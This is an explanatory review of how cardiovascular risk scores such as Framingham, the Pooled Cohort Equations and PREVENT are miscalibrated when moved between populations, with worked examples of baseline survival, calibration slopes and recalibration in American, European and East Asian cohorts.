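# Moving cardiovascular risk scores between populations: miscalibration, recalibration and lessons for AI models

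## What does a cardiovascular risk score calculate, and what does calibration mean?

A cardiovascular risk score is an equation that estimates the chance that a person with no known heart disease will have a heart attack, a stroke or a related event within a fixed period, usually ten years. It uses information a doctor can gather at an ordinary visit, such as age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. Guidelines in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe recommend that doctors use these scores when deciding whom to offer preventive treatment, often a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol).

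Researchers have published more than 360 cardiovascular risk equations. Most are based on cohorts (groups of people whom researchers examine and then follow for years) that began in the last century, and the best known drew mainly on white Americans and Europeans. The people whose data researchers used to build an equation are its source population, and the people whose risk doctors estimate with it are its target population. When the two differ, the score often still ranks people roughly correctly by risk but overestimates or underestimates how high that risk is. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in medical prediction models of every kind, from simple regression equations to machine learning.

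### Framingham and the scores that followed

Most of these scores use a method that goes back to the Framingham Heart Study, which the US Public Health Service started in 1948. Framingham, Massachusetts, was then a factory town of 28,000 middle-class residents, mostly of European origin, and the study's founders thought it representative of the country (Mahmood, Levy and colleagues, 2014, *The Framingham Heart Study and the epidemiology of cardiovascular disease*). Investigators enrolled 5,209 residents aged 28 to 62, examined them at regular intervals and recorded who fell ill. In 1957 they reported that people with high blood pressure had nearly four times the usual incidence of coronary heart disease (CHD), the disease of the heart's own arteries that causes angina and heart attacks. In 1961 they popularised the term "risk factor".

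Before 1967, researchers who wanted to consider several risk factors at once drew up a table with a cell for each combination, and after a few factors the table needed thousands of cells. That year, Truett, Cornfield and Kannel replaced the table with one equation that calculated risk from seven factors. The incidence of coronary heart disease was 30 times as high among men in the top tenth of predicted risk as among men in the bottom tenth.

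The best-known version came from Wilson, D'Agostino and colleagues (1998), in *Prediction of Coronary Heart Disease Using Risk Factor Categories*. They followed 2,489 men and 2,856 women aged 30 to 74, examined between 1971 and 1974, for 12 years, during which 383 men and 227 women developed CHD. They sorted blood pressure and cholesterol into the categories that American guidelines already used, so that a doctor could add up points on a single sheet and read off a ten-year risk. According to *Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk assessment* (Wong, Budoff and colleagues, 2022), the US cholesterol guideline of 2001 was the first to put the Framingham equations to clinical use, and it grouped patients by whether their ten-year risk was below 10%, between 10% and 20%, or above 20%. New Zealand, which had no cohort of its own, had already based national guidelines on an earlier Framingham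 equation in the 1990s. NIH's *The Framingham Heart Study* (2025) places the 1998 paper in the top 0.1% of NIH-funded publications by citation influence. Wilson and colleagues themselves cautioned that the equations suited people who resembled their subjects, who were white residents of one suburb west of Boston.

Others then built scores on larger or more local data. The Pooled Cohort Equations, which American guidelines adopted in 2013, combine several US cohorts and have separate versions for Black and white adults. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* describes their successor, PREVENT, which leaves out race and adds kidney function. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2024) reports that Britain's QRISK3 was built from the general-practice records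 of 7.9 million people and Europe's SCORE2 from 677,684 cohort participants. The World Health Organization's charts cover 21 world regions, though Wong and colleagues caution that the poorer regions required considerable estimation. China-PAR is based on two Chinese cohorts from 1998 to 2001.

| Score | Inputs besides age and sex | Predicted ten-year outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham (US, 1991, 1998, 2008) | Blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes | CHD including angina (1998); all cardiovascular disease including stroke and heart failure (2008) |
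| Pooled Cohort Equations (US, 2013) | Race, blood pressure and its treatment, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes | Heart attack, coronary death, stroke |
| PREVENT (US, 2023) | Blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes, kidney function, use of blood-pressure drugs or statins | Cardiovascular disease including heart failure, or its parts separately |
| QRISK3 (UK, 2017) | Blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, body mass index, ethnicity, deprivation, family history, diabetes and other illnesses | CHD, stroke, transient ischaemic attack |
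| SCORE2 (Europe, 2021) | Blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking | Fatal and non-fatal cardiovascular disease |
| WHO charts (2019) | Blood pressure, smoking, and either cholesterol and diabetes or body mass index | Heart attack, coronary death, stroke |
| China-PAR (China, 2016) | Blood pressure and its treatment, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes, waist, region, urban or rural home, family history | Heart attack, coronary death, stroke |

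A 10% risk on one of these scores therefore does not mean the same thing as a 10% risk on another. For example, the 1998 Framingham score counts angina as an event, but the Pooled Cohort Equations do not. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues found that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk in English records and SCORE2 underestimated it, but both errors shrank when the researchers counted the events each score was meant to predict.

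### The formula

Most of these scores come from a method called Cox regression and share one formula:

risk = 1 − S₀^exp(LP − mean LP)

LP, the linear predictor, is the sum of a person's risk factors, each multiplied by a weight. In the 1998 Framingham equation for men, each year of age adds 0.048, smoking adds 0.523, and a high level of HDL cholesterol (the protective kind) subtracts 0.487. Mean LP is the same sum for someone with the source population's average value on every factor. LP minus mean LP is how far the person is from average, and the exponential function, exp, converts that difference into a ratio of hazards. A hazard is the rate at which people who are still free of the disease have a first event. Smoking alone multiplies the hazard by exp(0.523), or about 1.7.

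S₀, the baseline survival, is the share of people with average risk factors who remain free of an event after ten years. If S₀ is 0.90, ten in every hundred average people have an event in that time. Someone with twice the average hazard in effect goes through the average person's decade twice, so their chance of avoiding an event is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and their risk is 19%. In a population where S₀ is 0.97, a person with identical risk factors and the same doubled hazard has a 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.941 chance of avoiding an event, and a risk of about 5.9%. The weights are the same in both populations and only S₀ differs, yet a doctor who used the first equation in the second population would overstate this person's risk about threefold.

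Wilson and colleagues work through a fuller example, a 55-year-old man who smokes and has total cholesterol of 250 mg/dL, HDL of 39 mg/dL, blood pressure of 146/88 and no diabetes. His linear predictor is 4.448, compared with 3.098 for the average man. The difference of 1.350 gives a hazard ratio of 3.86. Baseline survival for men is 0.90015, and 0.90015 to the power 3.86 is 0.666, so his risk is 33%. The points sheet gives 31% because it rounds at intermediate steps. If baseline survival were 0.97, his risk would be 11%.

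The weights in the formula describe how strongly each factor multiplies risk, while S₀ reflects how common the disease was in a particular place and period. For the 1998 equations, that was Framingham from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, where the average man had a ten-year risk of about 10% and the average woman about 4%. S₀ also depends on which events the score counts. *General cardiovascular risk profile for use in primary care* (2008) introduced a broader Framingham score that covers stroke, heart failure and disease of the leg arteries as well as CHD. Its baseline survival for men is lower, at 0.88936 in the version printed in MSD Manuals' *Framingham 10-year risk of general cardiovascular disease in men (2008 paper)*. S₀ and the mean LP describe the same average person, so a researcher who adapts the score to a new population normally replaces both.

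In PREVENT, the weighted sum includes a constant, the intercept. The sum equals the logarithm of the odds of an event, which a standard formula converts to a probability. The intercept has the same role as S₀ in the other scores, and it can be wrong for a new population in the same way.

### Order and level

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank people who will have an event above those who will not. It is usually measured by the C-index (or C-statistic). *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines this as the proportion of all pairs of one person who had the event and one who did not in which the person who had the event had the higher predicted risk. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The 1998 Framingham equations reached 0.74 in men and 0.77 in women on the data used to develop them, whereas counting risk factors gave 0.69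 and 0.72.

The C-index depends on the order of the predicted risks but not their size, so halving every prediction, or replacing an S₀ of 0.90 with 0.97, leaves it unchanged. Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, therefore requires separate measures.

The simplest measure of calibration is the predicted-to-observed ratio, which is the mean predicted risk divided by the risk observed in the target population. A ratio above 1 means that the model overestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues give a British example in which the model that ranked people very slightly better was less well calibrated. In a test on two million patients, an older score from the Framingham family had a C-index of 0.776, compared with 0.771 for an early QRISK model. But the Framingham score overestimated risk, and at the 20% threshold then in use it would have classified 206 of every 1,000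 men aged 35 to 74 as high-risk, compared with 110 for QRISK.

A model can get the average risk right and still predict risks that are too high for high-risk people and too low for low-risk people. The calibration slope detects this. Researchers estimate it by fitting the model's linear predictor to outcomes in the target population, and the slope is the factor by which the predictor must be multiplied to fit them. A slope of 1 means the predictions have the right spread, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. Suppose S₀ is correct at 0.90 but the slope is 0.65. Someone to whom the model assigns four times the average hazard then has only about 2.5 times the average, so the model predicts a risk of 34% when the true risk is 23%. Someone with a predicted risk of 2.6% has a true risk of about 4.2%.

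Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, measured all three properties in 79,497 Chinese adults aged 40 to 79 in the Kailuan study. Within ten years, 4,425 of them had a heart attack or an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery). The ratios below are predicted-to-observed, the inverse of those in the paper.

| Score and sex | C-index | Predicted-to-observed ratio | Calibration slope |
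|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations, men | 0.675 | 1.54 | 0.65 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations, women | 0.735 | 1.18 | 0.66 |
| China-PAR, men | 0.685 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| China-PAR, women | 0.738 | 1.93 | 0.96 |
| PREVENT, men | 0.685 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| PREVENT, women | 0.737 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The three scores have nearly the same C-index within each sex, but among men one overstates risk by half and another understates it by almost a quarter. In women, China-PAR has a nearly perfect calibration slope but predicts almost twice the observed risk, so a good slope alone does not show that a score is well calibrated. Yet Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Use and misuse of the calibration slope*, found that 17 of 33 validation papers from 2017 and 2018 used the slope as their only measure of calibration. The Pooled Cohort Equations may overpredict partly because they include strokes of every kind,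 while Li and colleagues counted only ischaemic ones.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting the whole calibration curve, with predicted risk on one axis and the observed share of events on the other. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% have an event, and likewise at other levels of risk. A precise curve needs a large sample, and they cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the event and 200 without. They advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a common check, because its single p-value does not show the direction or size of the error. They regard calibration for every possible combination of risk factors as utopian.

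Calibration has to be checked on new people, because a model's average prediction matches the event rate almost automatically in the data used to build it. Predictions that are too high or too low on average therefore stay hidden until external validation, which tests the finished model on people whose data played no part in building it. *Combination of Cardiovascular, Kidney, and Metabolic Diseases in a Syndrome Named Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic* reports that PREVENT was fitted to 25 data sets with over three million people, then tested on more than three million others from 21 further data sets. All of them were American adults, and external validation in a model's source country doesn't show how well it will predict risk abroad.

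### What counts as the observed risk

The observed risk is an estimate, because over ten years some people move away, leave the study or die of something else. Li and colleagues used the standard method for handling dropouts, the Kaplan–Meier method. If five of 100 people have an event in the first five years, the chance of getting through that period without one is 95/100, or 0.95. If 15 others then leave the study, 80 remain, and if four of those have an event in the next five years, the chance of getting through the second period is 76/80, also 0.95. The chance of getting through all ten years is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the ten-year risk is 9.75%. The real calculation takes a new step at every event. A plain count of nine events in 100 people would give 9%, as if none of the 15 could have had an event after leaving. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that those who left had the same later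 risk as those who stayed, which is reasonable for people who moved house but doubtful for people who stopped attending because they were ill.

The assumption fails outright for people who die. Suppose the 15 died of cancer instead of leaving. Treating them as dropouts still gives 9.75%, which is the risk in an imaginary population where nobody dies of other causes. In fact, exactly nine of the 100 people had an event. The cumulative incidence method gives this 9% by adding the 5% who had an event in the first half to the 4% who had one in the second half (5% of the 80% still at risk). Statisticians call deaths from other causes competing risks. They make little difference in middle age but a considerable one in old age. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues fitted one model for cardiovascular events and another for deaths from other causes, then combined the two. They attribute a reduction in overestimation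 among elderly people to this approach.

PREVENT also adjusts for competing deaths, as *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* notes, while Li and colleagues treated deaths as dropouts when they estimated the observed risk. Treating deaths this way slightly raises the observed risk and makes PREVENT's predictions look somewhat too low. In a cohort with a mean age of 55, it is unlikely to explain much of a 23% shortfall in men.

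Incomplete records distort the comparison in the other direction. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues built their new British score, QR4, on English patients and tested it on other English patients and on 3.5 million people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It ranked people well everywhere, with a C-index above 0.8, but its calibration slope was about 0.9 in England and between 1.09 and 1.40 in the other three nations. They attributed the miscalibration there to missing some heart attacks and strokes, because they had only general practitioners' records for those nations, whereas in England they could also link hospital and death records. Unrecorded events lower the observed risk, so a sound score appears to overestimate risk.

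## How wrong was the Framingham score outside Framingham?

In the 1990s American and European guidelines began to match the intensity of treatment to a patient's absolute risk, the actual chance of an event. Doctors' equations for estimating this risk came mainly from Framingham, so in January 1999 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute held a workshop on whether they worked for other Americans. Two publications came out of it. *Summary of National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Workshop on Cardiovascular Risk* (Grundy, D'Agostino and colleagues) reviewed the evidence cohort by cohort, and *Validation of the Framingham coronary heart disease prediction scores* (D'Agostino, Grundy and colleagues, 2001) gave the overall results.

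### Six American cohorts

The investigators gathered data on 23,424 people from six studies. One enrolled white and Black adults aged 45 to 64, another male doctors from across the country, and a third people aged 65 and over. The other three followed Japanese American men in Honolulu, Hispanic men in Puerto Rico, and Native Americans. To make the studies comparable, the team counted only "hard" CHD (heart attacks and coronary deaths, but not angina) and refitted the Framingham equations to predict it over five years. They also fitted a separate equation to each cohort's own data, as a benchmark for the best a local score could do.

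The Framingham equations performed reasonably well in white and Black men and women. In the cohort that enrolled both white and Black participants, the predicted level of risk needed no adjustment for either group, although high blood pressure raised risk more in Black participants, especially women. The results from the study of doctors also agreed with Framingham's, but that study compared doctors who developed CHD with others of similar age and smoking habits, so it could check only the weights for blood pressure and cholesterol.

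The equations overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Grundy and colleagues estimated the error in Honolulu at about 25%. In Puerto Rico, each risk factor multiplied risk by about as much as in Framingham, but the predicted risk was too high. Grundy and colleagues called it "uncertain and disputed" whether the same was true for other Hispanic Americans. When the investigators adjusted the equations for each population's average incidence of CHD, the equations predicted risk in Honolulu and Puerto Rico as well as the local equations did.

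The two accounts are hard to reconcile on Native Americans. D'Agostino and colleagues reported that the score overestimated risk in Native American women. Grundy and colleagues wrote that Native Americans had much the same underlying risk as Framingham's residents, and that the standard risk factors carried at least as high an absolute risk for them. They did not separate men from women in that passage, which may explain some of the difference.

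The equations did worst among the oldest Americans, where they ranked people poorly by risk and also got the level of risk wrong. In the cohort of people over 65, cholesterol was a particularly weak predictor and diabetes a much stronger one than in Framingham. *Framingham Risk Score and Alternatives for Prediction of Coronary Heart Disease* reports a later test on 2,193 Black and white Americans with a mean age of 73.5. The C-index was only about 0.58 in both sexes, and the score underestimated risk by 51% in women and 8% in men.

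### Britain and Germany

European guidelines had adopted Framingham equations too, and in England and Wales the national standard was to offer treatment to people with a ten-year CHD risk of 30% or more. In *Predictive accuracy of the Framingham coronary risk score in British men*, Brindle, Emberson and colleagues (2003) tested these equations on 6,643 men aged 40 to 59 from 24 British towns. The men joined the study between 1978 and 1980, and fewer than 1% dropped out.

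The equations predicted 270 coronary deaths within ten years, but 183 occurred. They predicted 1,062 coronary events of all kinds, including angina, but 677 men had one. The proportional error was about the same for men at low and high risk, so dividing the predicted risk of coronary death by 1.47 brought it close to the observed rate at all risk levels. This correction lowers a predicted 5% risk of coronary death to 3.4%.

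Differences in record-keeping probably do not explain the gap. The British study could have missed silent heart attacks, which Framingham's investigators counted, but the equations overestimated deaths nearly as much as they overestimated all events. British death certificates also tended to over-report CHD, which would make the overestimate look smaller than it was.

In Britain, the score overestimated risk most in the south of England, the Midlands and Wales, and less in Scotland and the north, where CHD was more common. Brindle and colleagues also cite a Scottish statin trial in which the Framingham prediction for the untreated group was close to the observed rate. About 1.6% of that group had a coronary event each year, roughly the annual rate that the equations had wrongly predicted for the men of the 24 towns. The rate was also near 1.6% in Whickham, in north-east England, where predictions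 were about right for people at higher risk and too low for the rest. The Whickham investigators used a very broad definition of CHD, though, so their rate may be inflated.

The 30% threshold missed most of the men who later had an event, both before and after recalibration. The original equation put 444 men above the threshold, and they included 106 of the 677 men who had an event (16%). After recalibration, only 0.5% of men were above it, and they included 12 of the 677. With a threshold of 15%, the recalibrated equation would have selected 17% of all the men and 37% of those who had an event.

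German researchers reported a larger error in the same year when they applied Framingham equations to two cohorts, MONICA Augsburg and PROCAM, which together included more than 14,000 men and women aged 35 to 64. Predicted risk was about twice the observed risk in both sexes. The ratio stayed near 2 at every age, but the gap in percentage points widened with age because the risks were higher. The researchers thought their studies might have missed some silent heart attacks and sudden deaths, but even after allowing for these, they estimated that the equations overpredicted risk by 50% or more. The British and German participants, like Framingham's, were mostly of European origin, so the problem also affected populations with similar ancestry to Framingham's.

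### China and Korea

The errors in East Asia were several times larger. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2004), including D'Agostino, tested the hard-CHD equations on 30,121 adults aged 35 to 64 in the Chinese Multi-provincial Cohort Study, who had 191 hard CHD events. The Framingham equation ranked the Chinese men by risk almost as well as an equation fitted to their own data (C-index 0.705 against 0.736). But among the tenth of men with the highest predicted risk, it predicted that 20% would have an event within ten years, and 3% did. The 3% is imprecise because it represents no more than about 50 men, but chance could not plausibly explain so large a gap.

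*Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction Models in China, Japan, and Korea* traces the error mainly to the difference in average risk between the Framingham and Chinese cohorts. Ten-year CHD rates were 8.0% in Framingham men and 2.8% in Framingham women, compared with 1.5% and 0.6% in the Chinese cohort. Liu and colleagues made the predictions much more accurate by replacing Framingham's average risk and average risk-factor levels with the Chinese ones, but results from a later Chinese cohort raised doubts about even the recalibrated equation.

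That study recalibrated the equation and tested it on the same people. The Asia Pacific Cohort Studies Collaboration (2007), in *Cardiovascular risk prediction tools for populations in Asia*, tested its equations on people whose data had not been used to build them. It built one equation from 6,053 Framingham participants and another from 172,077 people in Japan, Korea and Singapore, using only age, systolic blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. It then tested both on 25,682 people in six Chinese cohorts, who had 542 cardiovascular events in eight years. Both equations ranked people well, with a C-index of at least 0.75, but the Framingham equation overestimated risk by 276% in men and 102% in women. The equation from the other Asian countries overestimated it by only 11% and 10%.

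The researchers then recalibrated the Framingham equation with disease rates from Japan, Korea and Singapore, not China. The recalibrated equation underestimated risk by 2% in Chinese men and overestimated it by 4% in Chinese women. On average, these errors were slightly smaller than those of the equation built from Asian data. In this case, disease rates from these countries were a good enough substitute for Chinese ones.

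In the largest single test, *A coronary heart disease prediction model* (Jee, Jang and colleagues, 2014) followed 268,315 Koreans aged 30 to 74 for a median of 11.6 years, during which 2,596 had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease. The average ten-year risk was 1.03% for men and 0.40% for women. The Framingham score predicted three to six times as many events as occurred, even though most risk factors had similar effects in the two populations. For example, smoking multiplied the hazard by 1.89 in Korean men and 1.71 in Framingham men. After recalibration with Korean averages, the Framingham score performed almost as well as the study's new Korean score.

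Part of the Korean gap comes from the study's design. Jee and colleagues acknowledge that the Framingham score was built to predict a wider range of CHD events than they counted. Their participants had also paid for private health checks, so they were probably healthier than average. But the researchers identified heart attacks from insurance claims, and an early check against hospital records confirmed only 73% of them. False cases would raise the observed risk and make the score look more accurate than it was.

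The table gives predicted-to-observed ratios from these tests. Because the researchers counted different events, and over different periods, small differences between rows mean little.

| Population | Events counted | Predicted-to-observed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese American men, Honolulu | Heart attack, coronary death | About 1.25 |
| British men, 24 towns | Coronary death | 1.47 |
| British men, 24 towns | All CHD, including angina | 1.57 |
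| German men and women | Heart attack, coronary death | About 2 |
| Chinese men, six cohorts | Cardiovascular events | 3.8 |
| Chinese women, six cohorts | Cardiovascular events | 2.0 |
| Korean men and women | Heart attack, coronary death | 3 to 6 |
| Chinese men in the top tenth of predicted risk | Heart attack, coronary death | About 6.7 |

### After Framingham

These tests are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the countries concerned have moved to other scores. Germany had its own recalibrated version of SCORE, the forerunner of SCORE2, by 2005, and Britain got its first QRISK score in 2007. The United States now has the Pooled Cohort Equations and PREVENT, and New Zealand built a score called PREDICT from its own primary-care patients. According to *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, Australia's 2023 guideline recommends a modified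 version of PREDICT, recalibrated for Australians. China has China-PAR, and Korea has scores of its own. *Risk prediction of cardiovascular disease in the Asia-Pacific region*, by Hageman, Huang and colleagues, presents a version of SCORE2 for the region.

Singapore is an exception. It kept a Framingham score and adapted it to its own population, most recently in 2023. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* reports that this version was generally well calibrated in two local cohorts, though it overestimated risk among Chinese and Indian men in one of them.

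Newer scores are also miscalibrated in some populations. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compares Asian American subgroups and reports the greatest overestimation among Chinese patients, with a calibration slope of 0.73. *Validity of the models predicting 10-year risk of cardiovascular diseases in Asia* (Nomali, Khalili and colleagues, 2023) reviews 16 studies that tested existing scores on the general population in Asia. These studies contain 21 tests of six scores. Fifteen of the tests were in China, Japan or Korea and six were in Iran, so the review does not cover South Asia.

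For the Framingham CHD score, the pooled predicted-to-observed ratio was about 4.8 in men and 3.6 in women. These averages come from only two studies, Liu's and Jee's, and the review made errors with both. Its table lists 816 events for the Chinese study, the sum of 191 CHD events and 625 deaths from any cause. For Korea, it attributes C-indices of 0.756 in men and 0.809 in women to the Framingham score, but Jee and colleagues reported them for a basic model fitted to Koreans. The published confidence interval for women does not contain the estimate. Both original studies found a large overestimate, so the direction of the error is not in doubt, but the pooled figures add little to them.

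The review is more informative about the scores that have been tested more often. Framingham's broader 2008 score overestimated risk in Asian men and underestimated it in Asian women. The Pooled Cohort Equations predicted on average about 90% of the observed risk in men and 55% in women, but results varied widely. Based on the spread among men, Nomali and colleagues calculated that another study of Asian men would probably find the equations predicting between about one-sixth of the observed risk and almost five times the observed risk.

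Some of that variation occurs within a single country. In the health records of 226,406 people in Yinzhou, in eastern China, the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated men's five-year risk by 63% and underestimated women's by about a third. In Fangshan, in rural Beijing, they predicted less than a quarter of the observed risk in men and about an eighth in women. Results from Korea also conflict. *Prediction of the 10-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease* reports that both Framingham and the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk in Koreans, whereas *Sex differences in the applicability of Western cardiovascular disease risk prediction equations* reports that both substantially underestimated it in Korean women.

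## Why did the scores rank people well but misstate their risk?

The usual explanation is that a score's weights transfer from one population to another, but its baseline survival, S₀, does not. Smoking, for example, would multiply the risk of heart disease by about the same factor in Seoul as in Framingham, and only the baseline risk would differ. There is strong evidence that baseline risk differs, but weaker evidence that the weights are the same everywhere. The scores still rank people well partly because ranking depends little on the weights' exact size.

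### What the scores leave out

The Framingham equations use only a handful of the many factors that affect the heart. DeFilippis, Young and colleagues (2015), in *An analysis of calibration and discrimination among multiple cardiovascular risk scores*, name salt, trans fats, second-hand smoke and pollution, which the common scores don't measure. *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease* notes that critics have faulted the Framingham score for ignoring deprivation, because the score overestimates risk in affluent populations and underestimates it in poorer ones.

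Suppose something in a country's diet halves everyone's hazard. The effect is the same as raising S₀ from 0.90 to 0.949, which is 0.90 to the power 0.5. The score still predicts a ten-year risk of 10% for the average person, whose true risk is now 5.1%, and 34% for someone with four times the average hazard, whose true risk is now 19%. Both predictions are nearly twice the true risk, but the ranking stays the same. A researcher can correct the error by replacing 0.90 with 0.949, without knowing what caused it.

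This explanation holds fully only if the missing influence affects everyone equally. Deprivation varies within a population, so two people with the same score can have different risks, and the score's C-index is lower than it could be. If poorer people also smoke more, an equation without deprivation will attribute some of deprivation's harm to smoking, and the smoking weight will be too large in a country where rich and poor smoke equally. Salt acts partly through blood pressure, which the scores include, so they miss only the rest of its effect.

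Differences in the measured risk factors should cause no error by themselves, because the doctor enters the patient's own values. *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction Models in China, Japan, and Korea* reports that Liu's Chinese participants had lower total cholesterol and higher HDL cholesterol than Framingham's residents, so the Framingham equation predicts a lower risk for them. If the equation's weights are right, the remaining overestimate must come from something it does not include.

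Researchers disagree about how much the measured factors explain. Menotti and Puddu (2026), in *Potential Similarity of Serum Cholesterol Multivariate Coefficients*, review the Seven Countries Study, which enrolled 12,763 men aged 40 to 59 in the United States, Europe and Japan from 1958 and measured their cholesterol by a single method. Average cholesterol explained 80% of the variation in CHD death rates between eight national groups. But this result rests on only eight groups, and a diet that raises cholesterol may also do other harm. The World Health Organization's MONICA project also compared populations and found that cholesterol explained no more than a quarter of the variation. Cholesterol cannot be the whole explanation, because even in the Seven Countries Study, men with the same cholesterol died of CHD at different rates in different regions.

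### Do the weights transfer?

*Prediction of mortality from coronary heart disease among diverse populations* (Diverse Populations Collaborative Group, 2002) provides the most direct test. It pooled 16 studies from several parts of the world, with 105,420 men and 56,535 women aged 35 to 74, divided them into 27 groups and compared equations for CHD death. The hazard ratios for age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes all differed between studies by more than chance would explain. An equation from one study usually gave inaccurate risks in another, but different equations applied to the same population ranked people about equally well. The C-index ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, depending much more on the population than on the equation.

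One reason is that changing a risk factor's weight alters the ranking only if the change is large enough to reverse the order of two people. In the 1998 Framingham equation for men, being 60 rather than 45 adds 0.72 to the linear predictor, and smoking adds 0.52. A 60-year-old non-smoker therefore ranks above a 45-year-old smoker who is otherwise alike. Their order would reverse only if the smoking weight rose above 0.72, which would mean that smoking more than doubled the hazard.

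Much of a score's ability to rank people also comes from age, and the risk of heart disease rises with age everywhere. *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* (Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022) tested Britain's QRISK3 on the records of 494,865 women and 473,392 men aged 25 to 84. QRISK3's C-index for women was 0.863 across all ages, but 0.708 among those aged 45 to 64 and 0.613 among those aged 75 to 84. A high C-index in a cohort with a wide range of ages is therefore weak evidence that the weights for cholesterol or smoking are right.

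In other comparisons, the weights looked much more alike. Menotti and Puddu report that the cholesterol weight did not differ significantly between regions after 25, 40, 50 or 60 years of follow-up. In the first 25 years, an extra 20 mg/dL of cholesterol multiplied the risk of CHD death by 1.10 to 1.15 in every region except Japan, where the ratio was 0.96. Few Japanese men died of CHD, so that figure is probably imprecise. In Serbia, average cholesterol rose steeply over 25 years, but the weight did not change.

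Two weights can differ even when a test finds no significant difference between them, as Menotti and Puddu acknowledge. In their 60-year comparison, the weight was 50% larger in southern Europe than in northern Europe (0.0051 versus 0.0034), but the p-value for the difference was 0.88.

*A comparison of the associations between risk factors and cardiovascular disease* (Woodward, Huxley and colleagues, 2005) combined 32 studies with 331,100 participants, three-quarters of them in Asia and the rest in Australia and New Zealand. It examined the associations between six risk factors and three causes of death over about four years. The hazard ratios were similar in the two regions, with two exceptions. Triglycerides (a type of blood fat) were more strongly associated with coronary heart disease in Australia and New Zealand, and blood pressure was more strongly associated with haemorrhagic stroke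 (bleeding in the brain) in Asia. With 18 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one difference of this size.

The calibration slope tests all the weights together. In *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* (2019), Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues reviewed 112 external validations from 38 studies, half of them in North America. The pooled slope was close to 1 for two Framingham CHD scores and the men's version of the Pooled Cohort Equations, and they attribute the error in these scores mainly to differences in baseline risk. The slope was about 0.8 for the women's version, which suggests that its weights were too large for other populations. Most of the validations had methodological weaknesses, often because researchers had left out people with missing data.

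In China's Kailuan study, the calibration slope for the Pooled Cohort Equations was only about 0.65 in both sexes, so the predictions were much too spread out as well as wrong on average. Treatment may explain part of this. Doctors offer preventive drugs mainly to people at high risk, and effective drugs lower the observed risk most among people with the highest predictions. The slope then falls below 1 even if the score's weights are correct for untreated people.

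Wrong weights can't explain the largest errors, however. If smoking multiplied the hazard by 1.3 in some country instead of the 1.7 in the Framingham equation, the equation would overstate smokers' hazard by about 30% and get non-smokers right. But the equation overestimated the risk of Korean men and women three- to sixfold, although most risk factors had similar effects in Korea. In *Equalization of four cardiovascular risk algorithms after systematic recalibration* (Pennells, Kaptoge and colleagues, 2019), four scores ranked 360,737 people in 22 countries about equally well, but on average one underestimated their risk by 10% and another overestimated it by 52%.

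### Time or place?

Framingham's baseline came from one town and one period, so if the score misstates risk elsewhere decades later, the cause could be the difference in time, place, or both. American data help separate these causes because they allow comparisons within one country.

Liao, McGee and colleagues (1999), in *How generalizable are coronary risk prediction models?*, compared Framingham residents examined between 1954 and 1958 with participants in two national health surveys, from 1971 to 1975 and 1976 to 1980. They followed the three groups for 24, 20 and 15 years, respectively. American death rates from coronary heart disease (CHD) had fallen markedly in the meantime, and the Framingham equation overestimated men's CHD deaths in both surveys, but its predictions for women were close to the observed rates. If risk had simply fallen equally for men and women, the equation would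 have overestimated women's risk too, so either women's rates fell less or Framingham's men had an unusually high risk. The weights in the equations fitted to each cohort also differed, especially among men, yet each equation ranked people about as well in the other cohorts as in its own.

Risk can also differ between groups in the same country at the same time. *Prediction of coronary heart disease mortality in blacks and whites* (Liao, McGee and Cooper, 1999) found that, in two national cohorts, an equation derived from white men overestimated Black men's coronary heart disease deaths over 15 years by about 60%. The models ranked Black and white men almost equally well, with C-indices of 0.76 and 0.77.

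The best-known test of the scores on modern Americans used the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), which recruited people from six American communities between 2000 and 2002. DeFilippis and colleagues analysed 4,227 participants aged 50 to 74 who had no diabetes. About 42% were white, 26% African American, 20% Hispanic and 12% Chinese. They compared the predictions of five scores with the events each score was designed to predict, over about ten years.

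| Score | Ratio, men | Ratio, women |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham CHD (1998) | 1.53 | 1.48 |
| Framingham CHD, version in the 2001 US cholesterol guideline | 2.54 | 1.46 |
| Framingham cardiovascular disease (2008) | 1.37 | 1.08 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations (2013) | 1.86 | 1.67 |
| Reynolds Risk Score | 1.09 | 0.79 |

The ratios are predicted risk divided by observed risk. Among men with a predicted risk of 7.5% to 10% on the Pooled Cohort Equations, about 3% had an event. The Reynolds score, which American researchers introduced in 2007, adds family history and a blood marker of inflammation. These additions did not make it rank people noticeably better than most of the other scores, so its more accurate estimates of overall risk probably come from the data used to build it.

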